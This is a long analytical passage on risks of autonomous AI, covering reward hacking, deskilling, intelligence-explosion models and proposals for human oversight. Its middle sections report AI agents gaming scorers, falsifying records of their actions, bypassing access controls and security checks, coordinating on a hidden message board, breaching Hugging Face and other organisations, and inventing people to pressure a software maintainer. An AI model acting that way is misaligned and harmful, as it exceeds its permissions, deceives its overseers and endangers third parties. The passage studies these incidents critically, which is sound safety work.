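The slower danger is that people lose the ability to judge. The best evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, it appeared within months and in people who already had the skill.

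Mathematicians might lose skills differently, because reading a proof isn't much like watching a screen for growths. Gowers fears that fewer people will spend years acquiring deep expertise, which would mean that some students never gain the skill. That would be harder to notice than a decline among working experts, because the students would have no earlier record for comparison.

Formal proof doesn't remove this risk, because someone who knows the subject well has to write the definitions. Loeffler and Stoll could state the Riemann hypothesis in Lean because they understood the zeta function, and other specialists could confirm that they had done it correctly. In a field that AI had created and no person had studied, nobody would know enough to write the definitions.

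## What goes wrong when a system chooses its own means?

Most verifiers check only the result. Lean's kernel doesn't check how a system came up with a proof, and a test suite passes any program that gives the right outputs. That hardly matters when the system can only write proofs. But an agent that can run code and use the internet might get the right output by finding a file of answers it wasn't supposed to see, and the verifier would accept it.

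Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts its answer and nothing otherwise. The permitted method works with probability p, and a forbidden shortcut works with probability s. The operators catch the shortcut with probability d, and then they subtract a penalty c. On average the permitted method earns p and the shortcut earns s − dc, so training favours the shortcut whenever

s − p > dc.

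If nobody looks at the method, d is 0, and the shortcut gets more reward on average whenever it is more likely to work. Harder tasks make p smaller, and on an impossible task p is 0, so even a shortcut that works one time in a thousand gets more reward on average than truthfully reporting that the task can't be done. The model doesn't have to calculate any of this, because reinforcement learning makes whatever scored well more likely. A model that learned to look for shortcuts during training may also look for them later, when they bring no reward.

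### Reward hacking, mistakes and malice

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes reward hacking as completing a task in an unintended way that raises the reward or makes it easier to get. Its classic example is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and kept collecting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. The agents that replaced Bun's broken functions with empty stand-ins did much the same thing, because the stand-ins compiled.

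An honest mistake differs from reward hacking because the system attempts the task and fails, as Aletheia did with most of its Erdős answers. A malicious system would aim to do harm. One way to tell the three apart is to consider what would happen if people fixed the measure of success. Mistakes would continue, a system that had been hacking the measure would have no reason to hack, and a malicious system would keep doing harm. Even without malice, reward hacking can hurt people, since the measure may give the system no reason to avoid hurting them.

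This happened on a small scale in 2024 with The AI Scientist, a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI that wrote and ran code for experiments, then wrote papers about the results. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. Sakana found this in its own tests and reported it.

In February 2025 Sakana announced another system, which wrote fast programs for graphics chips, and claimed that some ran up to 100 times faster than the usual code. Outside users soon found that at least one was slower. Sakana, which had not noticed the problem before publishing, then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the check for correct results.

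### A measurement spoiled by cheating

By June 2026 cheating was common enough to spoil an important measurement. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR (2026) got three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
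|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, although it thinks the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

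The lowest estimate may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly. The highest gives the model credit for answers it got by cheating. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several informative long tasks and puts the upper limit at more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. An employer would have a similar problem, because an agent could return long pieces of finished work without showing how much it had done by permitted means.

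### The model that posted in public

The OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes other things it did while a limited number of people inside the company used it.

In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions are to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way past the controls that blocked outside access, then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part.

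OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The harm was slight. The conflicting instructions partly excuse the choice of GitHub, but they don't excuse bypassing a control meant to prevent this.

On another problem, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security check blocked it, the model got around the check and told its user what it was doing. OpenAI points out that each action in a sequence like this can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the outcome. OpenAI paused access to the model, added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, and later restored limited access.

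OpenAI published this account on 20 July and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since then. The same day, its investigators linked other OpenAI models to an attack on another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents responsible were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what its models could do, but the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

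Many ExploitGym tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. The agents could discuss them because some had found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. It also counts about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. About 95% of the agents involved used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

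METR's investigators, who could read the agents' written reasoning, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how their test was scored. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct strings. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym, from which they concluded that the scorer would reject a string obtained the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. This differs from the earlier account in Fortune (2026), which reported on 29 July that the models had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

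METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 of them and interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how they had obtained the string, so they could have submitted it on the first day and passed.

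An engineer at Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' reasoning supports this but also shows that many recognised they were going beyond their task. One wrote that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it would mean manipulating a real person. None alerted a human, and METR found at most six that considered it.

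Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. METR found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all in small and obvious tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

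Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs and failed to act on them. In late May, nearly eight weeks before the alert, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team's repairs happened to erase the messages, but the people in charge didn't realise what the messages meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses, which it hadn't been running on these tests, would have alerted its staff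 more than a day before the breach.

METR's account is the best available, but its heavy reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts is a serious weakness, because that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they used the model to help. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have if it had lied.

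### Three breaches and 122 runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models' task was to find a secret hidden in a fictional scenario (Fortune, 2026). The tests should have been sealed off from the internet, but they weren't. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the incidents to a configuration error and a misunderstanding with its testing partner, not to deliberate attempts to escape.

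The three models behaved differently once they reached real systems, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. The earliest cases occurred in April, about three months before Anthropic found them, and two of the three organisations had not noticed the breaches.

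The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its own case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models, for which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

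AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems about three days after this behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of real harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

### Bad tests or a growing tendency?

Most of these incidents can be read as accidents of testing. The agents had been told to hack something, so attacking the wrong target was a smaller step for them than it would be for an agent doing mathematics. Many had impossible tasks. AISI sometimes misconfigured its instructions, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond the task to succeed. The companies had also removed safeguards that are present in the versions their customers use. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and harness used in ChatGPT, the models'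 propensity to attack its infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

That is a large improvement, but it may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If one in ten unprotected agents would attack, a hundredfold reduction leaves one in a thousand, or 20 out of 20,000.

Bad settings also don't explain everything. They explain how Claude Opus 4.7 could reach a real database, but not why it continued after recognising that the database was real. Some of AISI's agents went beyond their task even though they had the instructions needed to solve it properly. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's ordinary software tasks, and the model that posted on GitHub was trying to train a small language model.

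The more worrying interpretation is that the tendency grows as models become more capable and work for longer. OpenAI's evidence partly supports this. Earlier models gave up where the long-running model kept trying. In a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common, and training then reinforced them. During the tests, some agents took greater risks as they put more effort into reasoning.

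But long runs would produce more incidents even if the tendency stayed the same. The formula for repeated attempts applies to forbidden actions too. If each action independently has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the agent's authority, the chance of an incident is 1% in a run of 100 actions and 63% in a run of 10,000. More capable models will also succeed at some forbidden actions that weaker ones tried and failed to carry out. Companies found several of these incidents only because they started looking. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies.

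Ability can't be the whole explanation either. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). Both are leading models, so differences in training may matter a great deal. But some agents reused what earlier ones had left online, so the runs weren't independent and the gap could be partly luck.

A better experiment would give models of different ability the same solvable tasks, tell them clearly what they may not do, and keep the normal safeguards on. Researchers would vary the length of the tasks and count forbidden attempts per action, including failed ones. If the test settings were to blame, the rate should fall almost to zero. If it stayed well above zero and rose with ability, even on tasks of the same length, the worrying reading would be right. None of these incidents provides that comparison. On present evidence,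 the settings probably explain much of the incidents' seriousness, but bad test design doesn't fully explain the models' willingness to use forbidden means.

Even a falling rate of detected misbehavior could be misleading. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model were caught misbehaving much less often, it might be better behaved or it might have learned to avoid detection. Researchers would need access to a company's internal systems to tell the difference.

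### From forbidden means to a loss of control

The argument that this behaviour could lead to a lasting loss of control starts from the fact that some means are useful for almost any goal. Passwords, computing power and freedom from interruption would help an agent cheat on a test, but also do nearly anything else. An agent that learns to take whatever helps could therefore end up resisting its operators even if that was never its goal. If it became capable enough to keep running on computers its operators didn't control, they might not be able to stop it.

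Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the last part of this argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, using Hugging Face as their example. They warn that more capable systems might form persistent networks outside their operators' infrastructure and act against human interests. They think this could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction.

The July attack matches the early steps quite well. METR classified 66 of the 100 agents as interested in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials beyond what they needed for a particular task. Some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. One agent that was running out of budget passed its notes to another with more, so the project continued after the first agent's run ended. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

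The later steps are missing. The agents were still trying to pass a test, and their models ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. Many of the agents stopped at about the same time on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and the attack soon faded. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. OpenAI later deactivated the research model and restricted access to it.

There is also reason to doubt that the later steps will follow naturally. Companies reward models for results over hours or days, which should teach the models to get a good score soon rather than to pursue power over years. That makes reward hacking more likely than a long-term plan to escape. This argument is weaker if companies train agents on much longer projects, because plans that take months could then earn reward.

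The evidence would look much worse if an agent copied itself to outside computers, kept pursuing a goal after its task had ended, or systematically hid its actions from people. METR saw only rare and weak signs of agents hiding their actions from people in July. But its investigation covered one week of the incident and did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

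## What if the thing being designed is the next AI system?

When an AI system designs a better AI system, the new system can do the next round of work, whereas designing a better chip doesn't change the agent that designed it. This is I. J. Good's loop, and many researchers who worry about autonomous AI worry about this case most. Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less.

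Rapid AI progress would be dangerous even if every system worked as intended. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does now, a system that spent eight weeks in safety review would come out behind the latest systems by what is now 80 weeks of progress. Defences that need physical work would fall furthest behind. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. In computer security, where attack and defence are both digital, defence might keep pace.

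Small leads would also become large ones. A company or country three months ahead would be two and a half years ahead at today's pace of progress. Chan and colleagues point out that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. A country that expected its rival to pull ahead might attack first.

The danger most specific to this case is that people stop doing the work in which they would notice faults. Researchers who build a model themselves see strange results and look into them. If AI systems write the code, prepare the training data and run the tests, people have fewer chances to notice a fault and eventually lose the expertise to recognise one. Unlike a badly designed chip, a model with unwanted goals could also "poison" the development of its successors, for instance by preparing training data that gives them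 the same goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool the scorer of their own test. An automated AI researcher that behaved the same way might be writing the test for the next model.

How much of this happens, and how fast, depends on whether AI systems that do AI research would really speed it up so much.

### A model of the loop

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, because a company can put a better model to work almost immediately, while better chips take years to design and manufacture. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a company gets out of a fixed stock of chips. If A doubles, the same chips might run twice as many copies of a model. Let L be the amount of research labour. Economists often describe innovation with an equation like this one, which leaves out a constant that sets the units:

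dA/dt = A^(1−b) · L^a.

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The exponent a measures how much extra researchers help. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if a is smaller, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = L^a / A^b.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises, so companies have to keep hiring to maintain their pace. After full automation, the researchers are programs running on the company's chips. Doubling A then doubles the number of researchers, so L grows in proportion to A and the growth rate varies as A^(a−b). Progress accelerates if a is larger than b, or equivalently if r = a/b is larger than 1.

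| | a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | a = 0.3, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Growth rate after A doubles once | 15% higher | 7% lower |
| Growth rate after A doubles ten times | 4 times as high | Half as high |

In the first case, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the model would fit infinitely many doublings into just under three years, which is impossible. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) calls sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption and notes that frictions in finite systems usually flatten the curve into an S-shape long before it becomes vertical. The model can therefore describe only a limited period, and nobody knows how long.

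In the second case, full automation would also suddenly increase the number of researchers, which makes this case less reassuring than it looks. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. If AI systems as good as human experts needed no more computing power than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

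If those 20 million replaced 2,000 people, the workforce would be 10,000 times as large. With a = 0.3, it would make progress about 16 times as fast at first, before beginning to slow. This estimate is certainly too high, because the 20 million would use all the chips that now serve OpenAI's customers, they would need more chips for their experiments, and copies of one model are likely to have many of the same ideas. But a large one-off speed-up is still possible when r is below 1, which rules out only an acceleration that keeps going by itself.

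### What past research suggests about r

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research. The central estimates are all above 1, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, a is 1.40 and b is 1.01, so each doubling of A would raise the growth rate by about 31%.

Software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If each later doubling took 76% as long as the one before, progress would be ten times as fast after eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This assumes that r stays at its estimated level and that nothing else slows progress.

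The estimates of r are very uncertain. Their 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the names on published papers, which could make the estimates too high or too low. Their data also come from years when companies were rapidly buying chips, so some gains that look like better ideas may have come from more computing, which would make the estimates too high. The estimates mostly leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, which could make them too low.

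The 17-month figure is even less certain than r. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of a to b, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. If a is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers duplicate any of one another's work. With a = 0.5 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about 44 months.

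### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic has published the most direct figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Code is only part of research, so Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning does with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate this, and the share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) also reports the August figure.

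OpenAI says the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold over six months. The share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%. The figure shows how much OpenAI's researchers now use these models, but not how much useful research they get from them.

AI models are much better at some parts of AI development than others. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise something with a clear score, but often fail at complicated debugging. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a similar split at the Zhongguancun Academy in China, where researchers used agents throughout the development of a small language model. Nine of the main contributors rated the agents as more autonomous in running experiments, monitoring and deployment, while the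 design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms still depended more on people.

Outsiders can also examine a small version of the loop. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run at the company Weco AI in which one agent repeatedly rewrote another agent's code. After each rewrite, the system tested the new agent on AI research tasks, such as training a model to get a high score, and kept the rewrite only if the agent's solutions did better on data the agent had never seen.

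The system kept seven of the 99 rewrites, and the agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The rewritten agent also matched or beat the commercial one on four other benchmarks. On a separate set of tasks, its rate of cheating, or reward hacking, fell from 55% to 32%, although the system had not selected for this. Using hidden data to choose between agents may have helped, because an agent gained nothing from tricks that raised only its visible score.

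This is a real result, but the self-improvement was only partial, because the agent that did the rewriting stayed the same, as did the language models inside both agents. The seven improvements came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign that they were arriving faster. An intelligence explosion would need each generation to be better at making the next. When Srikanth and colleagues had one of the improved agents do the rewriting, it found further improvements, but they couldn't tell whether it was better at rewriting than the commercial agent.

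### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this without having to wait for full automation. They work out how much a better model speeds up the research that leads to the next one. In their model, progress accelerates without any extra people or chips if

(return on research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. To estimate the return on research, they compare how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They estimate the effect of efficiency on capability at about 6.5, based on how scores rise with training compute. The remaining factor is how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity, and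 it must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The evidence on that factor is thin. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, compounded, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching that threshold would have taken a gain of more than nine times. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and conclude that the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger.

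That conclusion depends heavily on rough inputs. One estimate they cite has efficiency growing tenfold each year rather than threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return on research would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7% per point, below 9%. Judging by OpenAI's 100-fold figure, research effort has probably grown faster recently too, which would push the threshold back up. The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers companies would need to publish.

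In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of development. On 5 November, METR published an outside review that found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had interviewed staff and seen results from unreleased models.

Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 to allow for other uncertainties. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with low confidence, and found that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers still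 used Claude mainly as an assistant.

In informal polls that October, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. The gap between 12 and 1.9 makes sense if AI speeds up only about half of the work, because even finishing that half instantly would only double the overall pace.

METR's review is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it has serious limits. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but without the evidence the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

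A single doubling also can't show whether the loop would keep going by itself. Researchers would need to see the pace keep rising while a company's number of staff and chips stayed level, and no leading company is likely to stop adding either.

### The sceptics' case

A sceptic can accept that AI makes AI research faster and still doubt that this leads to an explosion.

Research needs computing as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the number of automated researchers doubles and the number of chips doesn't, each researcher can run only half as many experiments. Limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. It is unsettled whether they have to, since researchers can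 already predict some large results from very small tests, and better researchers might need fewer tests.

Some software improvements also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability C depends on efficiency A and training compute T as follows:

C = min(A, T) · T.

With T = 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 has no effect until the company gets more chips. The real relationship is surely less strict, but there is good evidence that past improvements helped large models more than small ones. If so, estimates based on years of rapid chip-buying overstate how strong the software loop would be without new chips.

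The tenfold acceleration would also need software to double in efficiency eight and a half times, becoming about 360 times as efficient. The computing needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell even further, about 700-fold, between 2019 and 2026, but companies were adding chips throughout those years. Some parts of the software have little room left to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's computing power can at most double its speed.

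The largest training runs can last three months or more, but the forecast is for a year's progress in five weeks. That pace is possible only if most of the progress comes from improving existing models, or if training runs become much shorter. Companies can do some of each, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

Another objection is that AI systems may lack research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth an expensive experiment. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers. Fifteen of them distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that a few ideas matter enormously and most hardly matter, and that even experts with decades of experience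 struggle to tell which are which. Models that learn what is typical might be especially bad at this. In 2025 Anthropic's models matched people when choosing what to do next in AI research, and by April 2026 its best model made the better choice 64% of the time. These results weaken the objection, though picking a sensible next step is easier than recognising an idea that will change the field.

Even a genuine explosion might be narrow. AI systems could become extraordinarily good at optimising software and proving theorems, where a program can check the result, but improve slowly at work that needs laboratory experiments or people's cooperation. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. Politics could also slow progress. Local opposition and other obstacles have already stopped $85 billion worth of data centres in the United States over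 three years.

Finally, much of the evidence comes from companies that benefit when investors believe in rapid progress. People are also poor judges of their own speed, and a 2025 study found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. METR's review only partly answers this objection, because Anthropic decided what the public could see.

These arguments make a tenfold acceleration within 18 months look unlikely soon after full automation, though they don't rule it out. They are weaker against a speed-up of two or three times, which METR may already have found. They also do little to address the worry about oversight, since people can stop checking AI research because it is usually right, even if progress is no faster.

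### What 25 researchers expected

Field and colleagues held their interviews in August and September 2025, before most of the evidence above existed. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were at universities, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits. The researchers found some participants through papers and workshops on the subject, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations.

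Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason was that it would speed everything up and so make other risks worse, and almost as many feared that institutions would not adapt in time. Six raised the concentration of power, and another six raised the loss of jobs or relevance for researchers. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

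These numbers can't show how common the views are among AI researchers generally. People who had written about self-improvement, or whom a colleague recommended for having thought deeply about it, were likely to take it more seriously than other researchers. In the much larger University College London survey, only a small minority ranked anything of the kind first. The interviews are better evidence of why people disagree.

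Participants at the AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, with models steadily getting better at coding and finishing longer tasks. Those at universities more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly and their leaders encouraged it, while one academic said raising it could make a person look like "a bit of a crackpot".

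The two sides explained their disagreement differently. A company researcher said that colleagues had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. More sceptical participants replied that companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers admitted that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Both explanations are plausible, because people inside the companies see unreleased results that academics don't, but also have more incentive to believe that those results matter.

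Many participants expected companies to keep their best automated AI researchers to themselves. Field and colleagues report in their summary that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve such systems for internal use. In their detailed results, they report that half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep the systems internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes with a breakdown.

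The main argument for secrecy was that selling such a system would help competitors. Chips are also scarce, and one participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. In that case, a company would do better to use the system itself than to rent it out. But ten participants pointed out that companies have to show investors growing revenue, which is hard to do without selling the product. A company could still earn revenue by selling a weaker version and keeping the full one for itself.

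OpenAI's October manuscripts show that a company can use a model internally for important work before anyone else can try it. Mathematicians could at least read those results and look for errors. If an unreleased model did most of the research behind the next model, outsiders could test the finished product, but they couldn't see which decisions the earlier model had made or whether any person had checked them.

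## Which human checks should remain, and who would enforce them?

Serious proposals would have people check only some of what an AI system does. They differ mainly over whether a person steps in before the work starts, while the system is working, before anyone uses the result, or afterwards. An early check can prevent more harm, but the person making it knows less about what the system will do.

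### Before the work starts

The most restrictive proposal is not to build fully autonomous agents, which *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines as agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked 17 months after the paper appeared.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument against full autonomy depends on who controls the code. In simpler agents, the model may choose which tool to use and when to stop, but developers decide which functions exist, so they can block dangerous actions such as communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes new code may find a dangerous action that nobody thought to block. The researchers examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that risks to people grow as people give up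 control. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and recommend semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

One objection is that the definition is too broad. The scale of agents in the same paper omits the constraints and puts any model that writes and runs code at the top. A ban on that basis would cover AlphaEvolve, Claude Code and nearly every other system that programs. With the constraints included, the proposal is much more reasonable, because it would allow an agent to write any code inside a sealed computer. The computer must actually be sealed, though, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both ran tests that were less sealed than they believed.

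Supporters of full autonomy also say that it could correct human errors or help solve problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over even a very general AI. In their best example, American computers wrongly reported in 1980 that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The computers had only raised an alarm, so the example is a good reason to require a human decision before an irreversible action. That rule is narrower than a ban, and the example is little help in deciding whether an agent should write code.

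Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, would forbid systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. This would allow a coding agent with a fixed task but not one that chose its own goals. They would keep the ban even after the technology matures, because some of their reasons would still apply. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), however, points out that an agent may need to adjust its objectives to choose between conflicting values, as people do, though the same ability could let it adopt goals that people don't share. People might prefer to make some of those choices themselves even if a machine could make them.

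In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act or pursue goals in the world. One part generates theories to explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. People could use it for research or to guard an AI agent. As a guard, it would estimate the chance that each action the agent proposed would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

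The limit would have to be very low for long tasks. If the guard allowed each action up to a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, 10,000 actions could carry a total risk of about 1%. A larger problem is that anyone could turn the predictor into an agent by adding a program that repeatedly queries it for an action likely to achieve some goal, then carries out that action. So the proposal makes it easier to keep decisions with people, but somebody still has to stop others from adding such a program.

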